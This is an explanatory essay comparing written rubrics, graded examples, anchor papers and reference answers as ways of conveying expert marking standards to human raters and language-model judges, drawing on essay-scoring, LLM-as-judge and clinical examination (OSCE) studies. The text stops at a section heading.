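# Worked Examples and Written Criteria as Ways to Convey Expert Standards to Judges

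## What criteria, graded examples and reference answers each tell a judge

An expert standard is the sense of quality that a teacher, physician, lawyer or editor uses to decide how good a piece of work is, or whether it is acceptable. Experts seldom have time to assess every item themselves, so exam boards hire raters, medical schools train examiners, online platforms recruit moderators, and in the 2020s many organisations have begun to give the work to language models. A judge is any person or model that scores, ranks or classifies items on the expert's behalf. To judge well, they need the expert to put the standard into a form they can use. Most experts describe the standard in words or show work with their verdict attached, and many do both, often without knowing which of the two conveys the standard.

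### One answer in four forms

A geography lecturer has 400 answers to mark for one exam question, which asks why the summer of 1816 was so cold in Europe. The usual explanation starts with Tambora, a volcano in what is now Indonesia, which erupted in April 1815. The answers run from one line to a page, and marks run from 0 to 10. One student writes: "Tambora threw up so much ash that it blocked the sun, and the next summer was cold." The lecturer gives this 5. The student is right that the eruption dimmed the sunlight but wrongly blames ash, which falls out of the air within weeks. A haze of sulphate droplets high in the atmosphere kept Europe cold a year later. The student also cites no source.

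An assistant, or a model, will mark the other 399. The lecturer could hand over the standard in any of these forms:

| Form | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Written criteria | "Up to 4 marks for linking the eruption to reduced sunlight; up to 4 for an adequate explanation of why the cold lasted into 1816; up to 2 for citing a source." |
| Graded example | The sentence about ash, with the mark 5 beside it. |
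| Anchor | The same sentence, which the lecturer has picked from dozens of middling answers as the clearest case of a 5. |
| Reference answer | "Tambora put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed sulphate droplets. These reflect sunlight and stay up for a year or more, so the following summer was cold." A citation follows. |

Written criteria are any statement in words of what counts as good, bad or allowed, including rules, guidelines, policies and marking schemes. A rubric is a set of written criteria laid out as either a list of points to check or a description of each score level. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from education research that requires both criteria and descriptions of the levels of performance on them. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria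 for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) reserves the word "criterion" for a property of the work and "standard" for a particular degree of quality. "Cites a source" is a criterion, but the lecturer's rubric doesn't set a standard for how good the source must be to earn both marks.

The rubric also sets how the judge arrives at a score. In analytic grading, the judge decides each point separately and adds up the results (here 4 + 1 + 0 = 5). In holistic grading, the judge forms one view of the whole answer and converts it directly to a score on the scale.

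A graded example is a real or constructed item together with the score or decision an expert gave it. An anchor is a graded example that the expert picks to define what a given score means; essay-scoring programmes call such scripts anchor papers. A reference answer is a correct or model answer to the same question, against which the judge compares each response. These categories sometimes overlap. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) presents a marking system that doesn't use reference solutions, partly because instructors don't always have one written down and student answers with full marks can stand in for it.

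### What each form leaves open

The word "adequate" makes the lecturer's rubric ambiguous. The lecturer gave the ash explanation 1 of the four marks for why the cold lasted, but nothing in the wording rules out 0 or 2. The lecturer could add that an adequate explanation is "broadly correct about the mechanism", but the assistant would then have to decide what "broadly" covers.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that no amount of drafting would remove uncertainty about how a rule applies to some cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car count, partly because general words have imprecise boundaries and partly because the rule's author never thought about toy cars and so had no settled aim concerning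 them. In unclear cases, Hart argues, the rule works much as an example does, and people can only ask whether the new case resembles the plain one closely enough in the ways that matter.

Fixed criteria can also miss things altogether. Suppose a student points out that 1816 came late in an already cold decade, and that another large eruption, around 1809, had helped to cool it. The lecturer is delighted, but the rubric has no line for it. Sadler argues that this defect is built into analytic grading. Even if markers made no errors, analytic and holistic grading would produce different grades for many works, because a preset list often omits what is special about a particular piece. This argument is theoretical, not a measurement, and it applies to open-ended work, where good answers can differ a great deal, much more than to questions with one right answer.

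Examples have the opposite problem. Each one shows exactly what verdict a case received, but not why. In Hart's illustration, a father bares his head on entering a church and tells his son to watch how it is done. The boy can't tell from this whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly or put the hat under the seat. Similarly, the assistant might see two graded answers in the lecturer's pile, a 230-word answer that cites a source and scored 9, and a 90-word answer that cites nothing and scored 4. These marks fit both "good answers cite a source" and "good answers are longer than 200 words".

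*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested this problem with simple sentences that each had two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location, and were labelled X or Y according to one of them. People and models saw one labelled sentence from each class, chosen so that the pair could not reveal which feature mattered. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one of six tasks. When it did not, they mostly scored around 50%, as expected from guessing. The exception was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), where people got everything right without being told the feature, apparently because negation stands out to human readers. Models showed no such bias. When an example leaves the relevant feature unclear, people rely on their own sense of what matters, and a judge who shares less of the expert's background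 will interpret the example differently.

More examples narrow down which rules fit the marks, but how quickly depends on the examples chosen. Suppose nine answers in ten either cite a source and run past 200 words or do neither. A randomly drawn example then has a one in ten chance of telling the two rules apart. The probability that both rules still fit is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, after four examples and about 12% after twenty. A lecturer who deliberately picks a long answer with no source and a low mark can rule out the length rule with that one example.

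*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models. With enough examples, the error is at most βe^(−αN) + ε, where N is the number of examples, β is a constant, and ε is the error the model would make anyway. The rate α depends on the rival rule that is hardest to tell from the right one. The proof assumes that the model met the task in training and that any two candidate tasks produce statistically different examples. If every long answer in the pile cites a source and every short one does not, the second assumption fails for the lecturer's two rules, and more examples like these will not help. If the assistant discovers the mistake, it will be when a long answer without a source turns up.

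A reference answer shows a judge one good response, but not what earns the other marks on the scale. The sentence about ash differs from the lecturer's model answer in its mechanism, its detail and its missing citation, and the model answer doesn't show how many marks to deduct for each difference. The answer about the cold decade differs even more but deserves a high mark, so a judge who scores by resemblance will get it badly wrong. The method also relies on the reference being right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models false solutions to mark from, and the models' marks moved away from the human ones.

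### How a model receives examples, and how they mislead

A language model works from a prompt, the text it receives before it responds. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved or graded examples before the new item. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write its general form as [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x], where I is the instruction, the e's are k examples and x is the new item. A prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot". Zhao and colleagues' prompt follows the few-shot pattern: a general instruction to grade from 0 to 100, the exam question, five student answers with their human grades, and then the answer to mark.

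The simplest way to choose those five is to draw them at random. Retrieval instead picks the stored examples most similar to each new item. The usual technique converts every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then finds the examples whose lists are closest to the new item's. For a new answer about ash, retrieval would fetch other answers about ash along with the lecturer's marks for them. This should help most when the stored examples include close matches, which they probably don't for the answer about the 1809 eruption.

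Examples can also do harm. Anchoring is the effect of a score or example on the next judgement. An assistant may mark the same answer differently after reading a 9 than after reading a 3. Overfitting means learning features that the examples happen to have but that are irrelevant to the standard. If two of the three top-scoring examples mention that Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* during that cold summer, a judge may start rewarding mentions of *Frankenstein*. Its marks will then look fine on answers like the examples but be worse on others.

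### Two ways of being wrong

To find out whether any of this has worked, the lecturer marks five more answers and compares the marks with those of two judges.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's scores and the expert's. Judge A is off by 2 marks every time, so its error is 2.0. Judge B is off by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 2 marks, so its error is 1.4. B does better on this measure even though it gave every answer the same score.

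Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the expert's, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Judge A scores 1. Judge B has no order to compare, so the correlation is undefined. Yeadon and colleagues give a worse case: if five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives those same marks in reverse matches the expert's average and spread exactly but has a rank correlation of −1.

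Quadratic weighted kappa combines the two concerns. It measures agreement on the score scale beyond chance, and squares each disagreement so that large ones count most. The calculation divides the average squared gap between judge and expert on the same answers by the average squared gap when their scores are paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4/9.92, or about 0.60, for Judge A and 1 − 3/3, or 0, for Judge B.

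The judges need different remedies. One anchor could correct Judge A, such as an answer that the lecturer gave 6 and A would have given 4. If A concludes that it marks 2 too low and adds 2 to every mark, its error falls to zero. The same anchor would move Judge B from 7s to 6s and raise its error from 1.4 to 1.6, and an anchor at 9 would raise it to 2.2. Shifting B's marks up or down can't reduce its error, because 7 is already the lecturer's middle score. Judge B needs to learn what separates a good answer from a poor one, and correcting its scale doesn't teach that.

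Real judges tend to fall somewhere between the two. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three marked the weakest work too generously and the strongest too harshly. Human markers don't always agree closely either. The paper cites correlations between first and second markers in British psychology degrees that range from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. A judge can hardly be expected to agree with an expert more closely than experts agree with each other.

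### What a fair comparison would need

To learn what criteria and examples each contribute, an experimenter needs four conditions:

1. Neither: the judge gets the question, the scale and the new answer.
2. Criteria only: the judge also gets the lecturer's rubric.
3. Examples only: the judge gets graded answers and no rubric.
4. Both.

The experimenter needs all four conditions to tell whether criteria and examples overlap in what they convey. Suppose the judge's error is 2.0 with neither, 1.2 with criteria only and 1.3 with examples only. If the error is still 1.2 with both, the examples have added nothing that was not already in the criteria. If it falls to 0.5, each form has supplied something the other lacked.

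Giving a judge both a written criterion and graded examples may not work better than giving it the criterion alone. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by a criterion such as "delivery and timing craft", had a second model work out the criterion from the labels, and measured how well the reconstructed version reproduced the labels on new texts. For 449 criteria, they then added four labelled examples, two positive and two negative, to the first model's written definition. Recovery rose by an average of 0.006 bits for two of the models, where noise on a single criterion can reach about 0.05 bits, and fell slightly for three smaller ones. However, the labels on those examples came from the model itself, so they contained nothing of an outside expert's judgement. The result shows that adding examples is not enough by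 itself to help a judge, but it doesn't show that a lecturer's graded answers would be useless.

Beyond the four conditions, the comparison must use the same judge throughout, because judges react differently to the same material. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, found that three of four models marked about as accurately from a simplified rubric as from a full one, while the fourth got worse as the rubric grew more detailed. The test answers must not have been used to write the rubric or choose the examples, since otherwise the judge could do well from memory.

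The expert must also spend equal time on each condition, which is the requirement experimenters most easily overlook. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes to write and check a rubric for one case, at a cost of $29.50. If marking one answer takes three minutes, an expert could produce six graded examples in that time, and the rubric should be compared with those six. In the "both" condition, the expert should spend nine minutes on the rubric and nine on graded examples.

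Few studies meet all of this, mostly for practical reasons. Corsi and colleagues come close on the criteria side. They tested no rubric, a condensed one and a full one, crossed these with two other features of the prompt to make 27 versions, chose among them on a fifth of the assignments and tested on the rest. They left out graded examples, partly because staff who use these models usually just prompt them directly, and partly because the choice of examples is known to cause large swings in performance. The second reason also makes the full design difficult to carry out, because a different five examples might give a different answer, so a careful experimenter would have to try many sets in the "examples only" condition.

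Other studies tested different combinations of criteria and examples. Zhao and colleagues compared no examples, random examples and retrieved examples on three collections of student answers, all without a rubric. They then tested a rubric on a fourth collection, but only in addition to retrieved examples, never alone. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) started with a prompt containing a detailed rubric and three examples, then removed the examples in one test and replaced the rubric with a generic one in another. On one set of school essays, removing the examples cut quadratic weighted kappa from 0.663 to 0.503. The drop is large, but removing parts of a full prompt cannot keep expert time equal, because the full prompt always contains more of the expert's work.

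Another obstacle is that examples are sometimes added along with other material. When Huynh and colleagues improved their analytic essay rubrics, they added three examples and extra context together. For one set of essays, agreement with human raters on organisation then rose from 0.497 to 0.544 with GPT-4o as the judge and fell from 0.547 to 0.529 with a Llama model. The results don't show how much of either change the examples caused.

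Cost explains much of the neglect of expert time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did record it, reporting that 51 lawyers spent 242 hours producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences, worth an estimated $48,500. But it compared two ways for lawyers to give their verdicts, not two ways to instruct a judge. Wan and colleagues equalised computing effort by giving most of their methods for improving instructions the same labelled data and the same number of trial runs. They kept 80% of the items for testing on their main set of tasks. Their examples were answers the model had produced itself and got right, so they required hardly any expert time.

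Some studies also measure only how well judges agree with one another, which doesn't show whether they agree with experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement with one another, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 with full materials, 0.57 without the grading regulations and 0.47 without the model answer. Removing the model answer therefore reduced agreement more than removing the regulations did, but the judges could have been agreeing on the wrong marks. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without any expert labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

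## Essay scoring with rubrics and anchor papers

School testing programmes have to teach hundreds of raters the same standard at once, and they usually give them both criteria and examples. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what American pupils can do, tests writing in grades 4, 8 and 12 (roughly ages 9, 13 and 17). According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the survey, 328 scorers and 50 supervisors worked on the 2007 writing test from April to the start of July. A typical grade 8 prompt received about 14,000 responses.

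### How NAEP trains its scorers

Scorers learn one prompt at a time, in teams of about ten to twelve. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), the trainer reads aloud the prompt and then the description of each score level in the scoring guide, before taking the team through anchor papers and practice sets. Qualifying sets come last. Specialists pick all of these papers from about 200 real responses to the prompt.

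NAEP calls its rubric a scoring guide. According to NCES, each question in other subjects has its own guide, but writing uses a more general one with six levels. The anchor papers therefore have to show what those levels mean for a particular prompt. The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, had recommended a separate rubric for each writing task.

The Board also wanted low, middle and high examples within each score, and it was most concerned with the weakest paper that still earns a 6. In earlier tests, so few papers received the highest scores that a six-point scale often became, in effect, a four- or five-point scale. A scorer who knows only the description of a 6 may save it for perfect work, and seeing a flawed paper that earned a 6 corrects that. If the field test didn't yield varied papers at every score, the Board would consider revising or dropping the task.

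Examples also help produce the rubric. The Board suggests that experts and teachers read a wide sample of field-test papers, sort them into piles by score and write a description of each pile. This is slightly circular, because they are supposed to sort the papers by characteristics in a rubric they haven't written yet. NAEP's training papers also carry annotations that explain each score, so scorers don't have to guess which features of an example matter, as Hart's boy in church does.

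In the practice sets, scorers mark papers themselves and discuss the results. The trainer can then see who has misread the guide or drawn the wrong lesson from an anchor paper. The process also produces new rulings, since no guide covers every response. Trainers put scoring decisions on wall charts, and supervisors make sure everyone writes them down. When a new type of response turns up in a later year, staff add a note on how they applied the guide to it, according to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*.

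Group discussion in rater training may matter less than the materials. In a doctoral dissertation, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters on a statewide writing test to train either in a group or at their own pace with one-to-one help from a trainer. Both sets of raters then scored the same 50 essays with equal accuracy.

Qualifying sets check whether scorers have grasped the standard, without adding to it. Under the rules in NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), scorers mark two sets of 10 to 12 papers that already have official scores. On a six-level question they must match at least 70% of those scores exactly. A scorer who fails may get more training, work on probation or leave the team.

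Tests this short let some weak scorers through. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) followed 1,329 raters in another American programme, which required 70% agreement with the experts on at least one of two ten-paper sets. A rater who agrees with the experts 60% of the time in the long run would have about a 38% chance of passing each set and a 62% chance of passing at least one. The programme also failed any set with a score two points out, which lowers these chances somewhat. Even so, qualifying results predicted how accurately raters scored later, while experience and education did not.

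Once live scoring starts, a second scorer marks between 5% and 25% of the responses. NCES reports that on eight grade 8 prompts from 2007, the two scorers gave exactly the same score to between 57% and 68% of responses. For comparison, two scorers who each match the experts on 70% of papers and err independently would agree on at most 58%, because they would both be right on 49% and could make the same mistake on at most another 9%.

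All these scorers had both the guide and the anchors, so NAEP's figures can't show what either one contributed. To find out, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other the same.

### One rubric, two sets of anchors

In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009) had two groups of raters score the same pupils' writing with the same rubric but different anchor papers. One group's anchor papers came from a single grade, and the other's came from three. The groups differed in how high they scored the pupils' papers and in how they ranked them.

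The change in order is the more telling result. The researchers analysed the scores with Rasch models, which separate the quality of a paper from the severity of the person who scored it. In the usual version for essays, the log-odds that a paper receives score k instead of k − 1 are

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − C − Fₖ

where B is the paper's quality, C is the rater's severity and Fₖ is the difficulty of reaching score k. Models with more facets subtract further terms, for example for a harder task. If one group of raters is harsher, C rises by the same amount for every paper. Scores fall, but a paper with a higher B still comes out ahead. Suppose raters with single-grade anchors give two stories a 5 and a 4. A harsher group might give them a 4 and a 3. If the group with the other anchors gives them a 3 and a 4, general harshness can't be the reason.

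One possible explanation is that pupils of different ages earn high scores in different ways. A fourth-grader's 6 might be a lively story with a loose plot, while an older pupil's might be a carefully plotted story. Raters who have studied one of these stories will look for its strengths in the papers they score.

The anchors therefore seem to have conveyed at least part of the standard. Both groups read the same description of a 4, but the papers they had seen affected what they accepted as a 4. This matters for a programme such as NAEP, whose Governing Board wanted fourth-graders to be able to earn a 6. With anchors from several grades, the 6s might all go to older pupils. Osborn Popp and colleagues also see a problem for measuring progress. A pupil who scores 4 two years running may have improved a good deal if each year's anchors come from that year's grade, but hardly at all if the anchors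 stay the same.

In *Cross-state comparability of judgments of student writing* (Linn, Kiplinger and colleagues, 1992), readers from three other states scored each participating state's papers. Readers from different states generally ranked the papers alike but sometimes gave them very different scores, much as Judge A did with the lecturer's geography answers. An anchor could correct that kind of difference in scores. Osborn Popp and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of anchor can also change how raters rank the papers.

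Both groups used the rubric, so the experiment by Osborn Popp and colleagues doesn't show how much of the standard the rubric conveyed. Different raters used each set of anchors. The researchers reasonably presume that the anchors caused the difference in scores, but the two groups may have valued different things anyway, and no two groups order papers identically even with the same training. The sets also differed in their individual papers, not just their range of grades, so another choice of single-grade anchors might have changed the scores too. And the difference in scores doesn't show which set conveyed the experts' standard better.

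### A rubric without anchors or training

In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010), raters had a rubric but no anchor papers and almost no training in using the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two answers to a question about economic globalisation. The first was fluent and well punctuated, but it didn't fully answer any part of the question and cited no sources. The second answered every part and used proper sources, but they planted 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure in it. The rubric allotted 75 points to organisation, synthesis of the argument and understanding of globalisation, 15 to citing sources and only 10 to mechanics.

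Some of the raters were education students, most of them new teachers, and the rest were business and marketing students. The paper gives the total as 326, but its four groups add up to 336. Each rater marked one of the essays out of 100, first without the rubric and then with it.

| Raters and essay | Mean without rubric | Mean with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
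|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, fluent essay | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education, correct essay | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business, fluent essay | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business, correct essay | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

Under the rubric, the correct essay should have lost at most 10 points for its 20 errors in mechanics, and the fluent essay should have lost 15 for its missing sources before any deductions for content. Yet education students with the rubric scored the fluent essay almost 10 points higher, and business students scored the two about the same. The rubric even lowered the correct essay's score relative to the fluent one, by 2.7 points among education students and 4.5 among business students. It didn't bring raters closer together either, since their scores spread out in all four groups.

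Raters deducted an average of 5.5 points from the correct essay for mechanics and about 36 under the other criteria. They gave it 16.1 out of 25 for answering the question, but gave 18.2 to the fluent essay, which didn't answer it. The fluent essay also received 8.7 out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none. Specialists call this a halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality influences the scores for others.

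Some of the change between rounds may not be due to the rubric. Raters always marked without it first, so they were rereading the essay when they used it, and an earlier reading can shift a mark even when the criteria stay the same. The table of criterion marks also lists 467 ratings, more than the four groups can account for. The essays were deliberately extreme, since students who know a subject usually write about it better. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that a good rubric should be specific to the topic and come with exemplars, and that raters need training, but they tested none of these remedies.

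The rubric's layout may also be partly responsible for halo-like scoring. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found this pattern in a large standardised test of narrative writing and attributed it to the rubric's grid design, with criteria along one side and levels along the other. If they are right, changing the layout might reduce the effect without any example essays.

### Writers judging their own drafts

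*Mind the gap!* (Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues, 2013) compared a rubric, examples and both as aids for writers judging their own work, rather than for raters judging someone else's. One hundred second-year students on child development courses each drafted a two- to three-page research proposal. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first got a rubric with ten criteria and three described levels for each. The second got three exemplars that matched the rubric's levels and were labelled weak, average and excellent. The third got both the rubric and the exemplars. All the students had five days to revise, and two markers scored the original and revised drafts out of 30.

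| Help received | Students | First draft | Revised draft | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 1.54 |
| Exemplars | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 1.04 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 1.04 |

The effect size is the gain in standard deviations, so students with only the rubric improved by about one and a half. All the gains are large, but part of them may come from having time to revise. The study could not test this because the university's ethics board refused to allow a group with no help. However, in an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, students who revised without feedback did not improve.

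The rubric group led the other two by about two points out of 30. The test for a difference among the three groups gave F(2, 96) = 4.0, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 (the paper prints "less than 0.01"). This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from a single experiment.

The set-up may also have favoured the rubric, because the markers used it too, so students who had it knew how they would lose points. Lipnevich and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because students given both the rubric and the exemplars did no better than those given exemplars alone. They think the rubric made students check their own work, while those with exemplars were tempted to copy them.

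The students' comments fit this explanation. Those with three graded exemplars reported using only the excellent one. "Why waste time on weak ones?" one of them asked. They treated the excellent exemplar as a reference answer, so they made little use of the contrast between average and excellent work. They also liked the exemplars very much, and students with only the rubric wished they had one.

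A rater has more reason to study the weak and average examples, since many of the essays will resemble them. But the students who had both a rubric and examples relied mostly on the excellent example, and a rater who finds examples easier to use might also neglect the rubric.

### The case for rubrics and the case for anchors

Supporters of rubrics value them partly because they provide reasons for scores. In *The Essential Skill of Writing*, Oregon's training for teachers who score writing, facilitators explain each official score by pointing to the wording of the scoring guide. They are also told not to let anyone draw the session into an argument about whether the score is valid. Experienced scoring directors have already read the papers together and settled the scores, so the facilitators use the guide's wording to explain decisions reached by discussing examples.

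Written reasons also make appeals easier. A student who gets no marks for sources can point to the citations, but a student who is told that an essay is more like the anchor paper scored 4 than the one scored 5 has less to argue with. Rezaei and Lovorn's results support this argument in one respect. A score of 8.7 out of 15 for citing sources is clearly wrong when an essay cites none, and a single overall mark would have hidden the mistake.

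Another argument for rubrics is that they can list qualities that don't appear in the anchors, and they prompt the reader to check each one. A student in Lipnevich and colleagues' experiment described going through the rubric "line by line, point by point".

The main argument for anchor papers is that they fix what each score level means. The Governing Board expected sample papers to "further define and elaborate on the language of the rubric". A scorer's idea of "well-developed" can drift after a week of strong or weak essays, but a paper from an earlier year stays the same. NAEP relies on this stability to compare results over time. Scorers mark papers from earlier tests alongside the new ones, and staff check whether the average score on the old papers has changed.

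In benchmark rating, raters rely mainly on examples, scoring each text by comparing it with a few others of varying quality. This comes close to the "examples only" condition, which neither Osborn Popp and colleagues nor Rezaei and Lovorn gave their raters. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, tried it on writing by upper-elementary pupils. The scores broadly matched those from holistic and analytic rating, and they depended less on who the rater was and which task the pupil had done. However, raters who use benchmarks can bunch their scores near the middle of the scale, a milder form of Judge B's habit of giving everything a 7.

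## Clinical examiners and the performances they have just seen

Specialists carefully choose a NAEP scorer's anchor papers, but the scorer then reads hundreds of unselected papers, any of which might change the scorer's idea of what earns a 4. Medical schools are a good place to look for this effect because their examiners watch one student after another attempt the same task.

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students rotate through timed stations. At each one they perform a set task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient just back from abroad, while an examiner scores them on a prepared sheet. Harden introduced the format in 1975, according to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017). Every student gets the same tasks and the same sheet, which should limit the influence of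 any one examiner's preferences. At Keele University in England, examiners rate five aspects of the performance from 1 to 4 and add an overall grade from 1 to 7, so a station score runs from 6 to 27.

The marking sheet doesn't show what a performance worth a 2 looks like. In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025), 16 Keele examiners described how they prepare. Even the conscientious ones remained unsure what to expect until they had watched someone do the task, and several needed a few candidates to "get their eye in". They were taking part of their standard from the first candidates they saw. Experts have already scored an anchor paper, but examiners must score these candidates themselves, so one misjudgement can affect the next.

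Earlier performances can raise or lower an examiner's next score. Suppose a student who deserves 16 follows three students who scored 22. A contrast effect makes the student look worse beside the others, so the examiner might give 15. An assimilation effect moves the score toward the earlier ones, so the examiner might give 17. After three weak students, contrast would raise the score and assimilation would lower it.

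### Contrast in the laboratory

Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and two colleagues ran the first of a series of experiments online in 2011, with 41 physicians from England and Wales. The physicians watched videos of first-year doctors seeing patients. According to the University of British Columbia's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), the doctors in the videos followed scripts for good, borderline and poor performances. Twenty of the physicians, chosen at random, first scored three good performances, while the other 21 scored three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline videos on a six-point scale, on which 3 meant borderline.

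Physicians who had just seen good performances gave the borderline ones an average score of 2.7, while those who had just seen poor performances gave them 3.4. Of the first group's scores, 55% were fails and 8% were clear passes, compared with 24% and 40% of the second group's. The scale's labels ran from "well below expectations" to "well above expectations", but the physicians' expectations still shifted with the performances they had just seen.

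Nobody in that experiment saw the borderline videos first, so the gap could have come from good performances lowering the scores that followed, poor ones raising them, or both. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) found both effects among 61 clinicians who watched videos in different orders. A borderline performance averaged 3.55 when it came first and 2.96 straight after just one good performance (an effect of 0.7 standard deviations). A good performance averaged 4.36 when it came first and 5.01 after just one poor one (1.3 standard deviations). The clinicians' written feedback became warmer or harsher along with the scores, so their impressions had changed, not just the way they turned impressions into numbers.

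Examiners don't seem to notice that the performances they have just seen affect their scores. Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013), in *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, had some doctors score videos of first-year doctors from best to worst and others score them from worst to best. The first group's scores averaged 2.97 and the second's 3.50. The examiners also estimated what share of other first-year doctors would do better than the one in the video, partly to test whether thinking about typical performance would weaken the effect. These estimates also differed, at 57% in the first group and 43% in the second. How confident the examiners felt was unrelated to how much the order affected them.

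Seeing a good performance first might stretch the examiner's mental scale, so that later performances score lower. It might also change what the examiner notices. Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates, in *Comparatively salient*, looked for signs of this second effect in the feedback from the 2015 experiment by asking 45 people to group the comments by content. Most clinicians who saw the borderline performance first described the doctor's history-taking as reasonably thorough. Among those who saw it after the good performance, which included a detailed history, only one did, and more criticised disorganised, closed questions.

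A stretched scale would be the same problem Judge A had in the geography example, but a change in what examiners notice could also alter which students rank higher. A student who takes a mediocre history but has an excellent manner may lose more from following a brilliant history-taker than a student with the opposite strengths. Gingerich and colleagues leave open whether this change in attention is a bias, since a comparison can also draw attention to a real weakness.

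### Does contrast appear in real examinations?

Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analysed scores from a clinical assessment for new British doctors and a set of selection interviews at the University of Alberta. Candidates tended to score lower after stronger candidates. The average of the previous three scores predicted the next score better than the most recent one alone did, and the pattern explained up to 11% of the variation in scores. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, as the researchers expected, because real candidates differ less than scripted ones. But without a fixed performance to compare, the researchers couldn't be sure that the examiners had caused the pattern.

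Keele's third-year OSCE offered a better test. For each station, researchers filmed a few volunteer students, then gave examiners the videos on tablets to score between live students. Half the examiners saw one pair of videos early in the session and another pair late, and the other half saw the pairs in reverse order. Because the live students varied, the same video came after strong students for some examiners and after weak ones for others. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, analysed the resulting 157 scores from 38 examiners.

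They found no contrast effect. Videos scored an average of 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, a small difference in the direction of assimilation that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 2 points of assimilation to 0.8 points of contrast. Yeates and colleagues give 0.6 standard deviations as the typical effect in the laboratory. Scores in this exam had a standard deviation of 3.7, so an effect of that size would have been about 2.2 points.

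The live students, however, provided a much weaker test than scripted videos. In the "stronger" condition the previous three students averaged only 3.1 points above the video, and in the "weaker" condition 3.6 below it. A regression on all the scores from the exam helps because it estimates the effect per point. Each extra point in the predecessors' average was associated with a drop of 0.016 points in the next score (standard error 0.04). Even at the end of the 95% interval with the largest drop, following students who averaged ten points higher would lower a student's score by less than one point.

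The method may still have hidden some contrast. The researchers classed the preceding students as strong or weak by the scores the same examiner had just given them. An examiner who was temporarily generous would give high scores to both the live students and the video, which looks like assimilation and could cancel out a real contrast effect. The analysis adjusted for examiners who were generous throughout, but not for temporary changes in generosity.

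Examiners did become stricter as the session went on. The same videos averaged 19.9 in the first eight positions and 18.6 later, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Nearly a quarter of performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a change of that size to alter the result. Yeates and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because the full set of live and video scores showed no clear decline. They suggest that examiners may have tired, or may have revised their standards as they saw more students. If examiners were revising their standards, they were learning from all the students they had seen without reacting much to the last three.

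The researchers also consider why they found no contrast effect. Keele's examiners received the correct diagnosis and prompts specific to the task, while a doctor who assesses a trainee on a ward must also work out what is wrong with the patient. The examiners had also scored and discussed videos in a training session several months earlier. But neither the prompts nor the training had given them a common standard. After adjustment for which videos they saw, their average scores still ranged from 13.2 to 26.1.

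### Why essay raters went the other way

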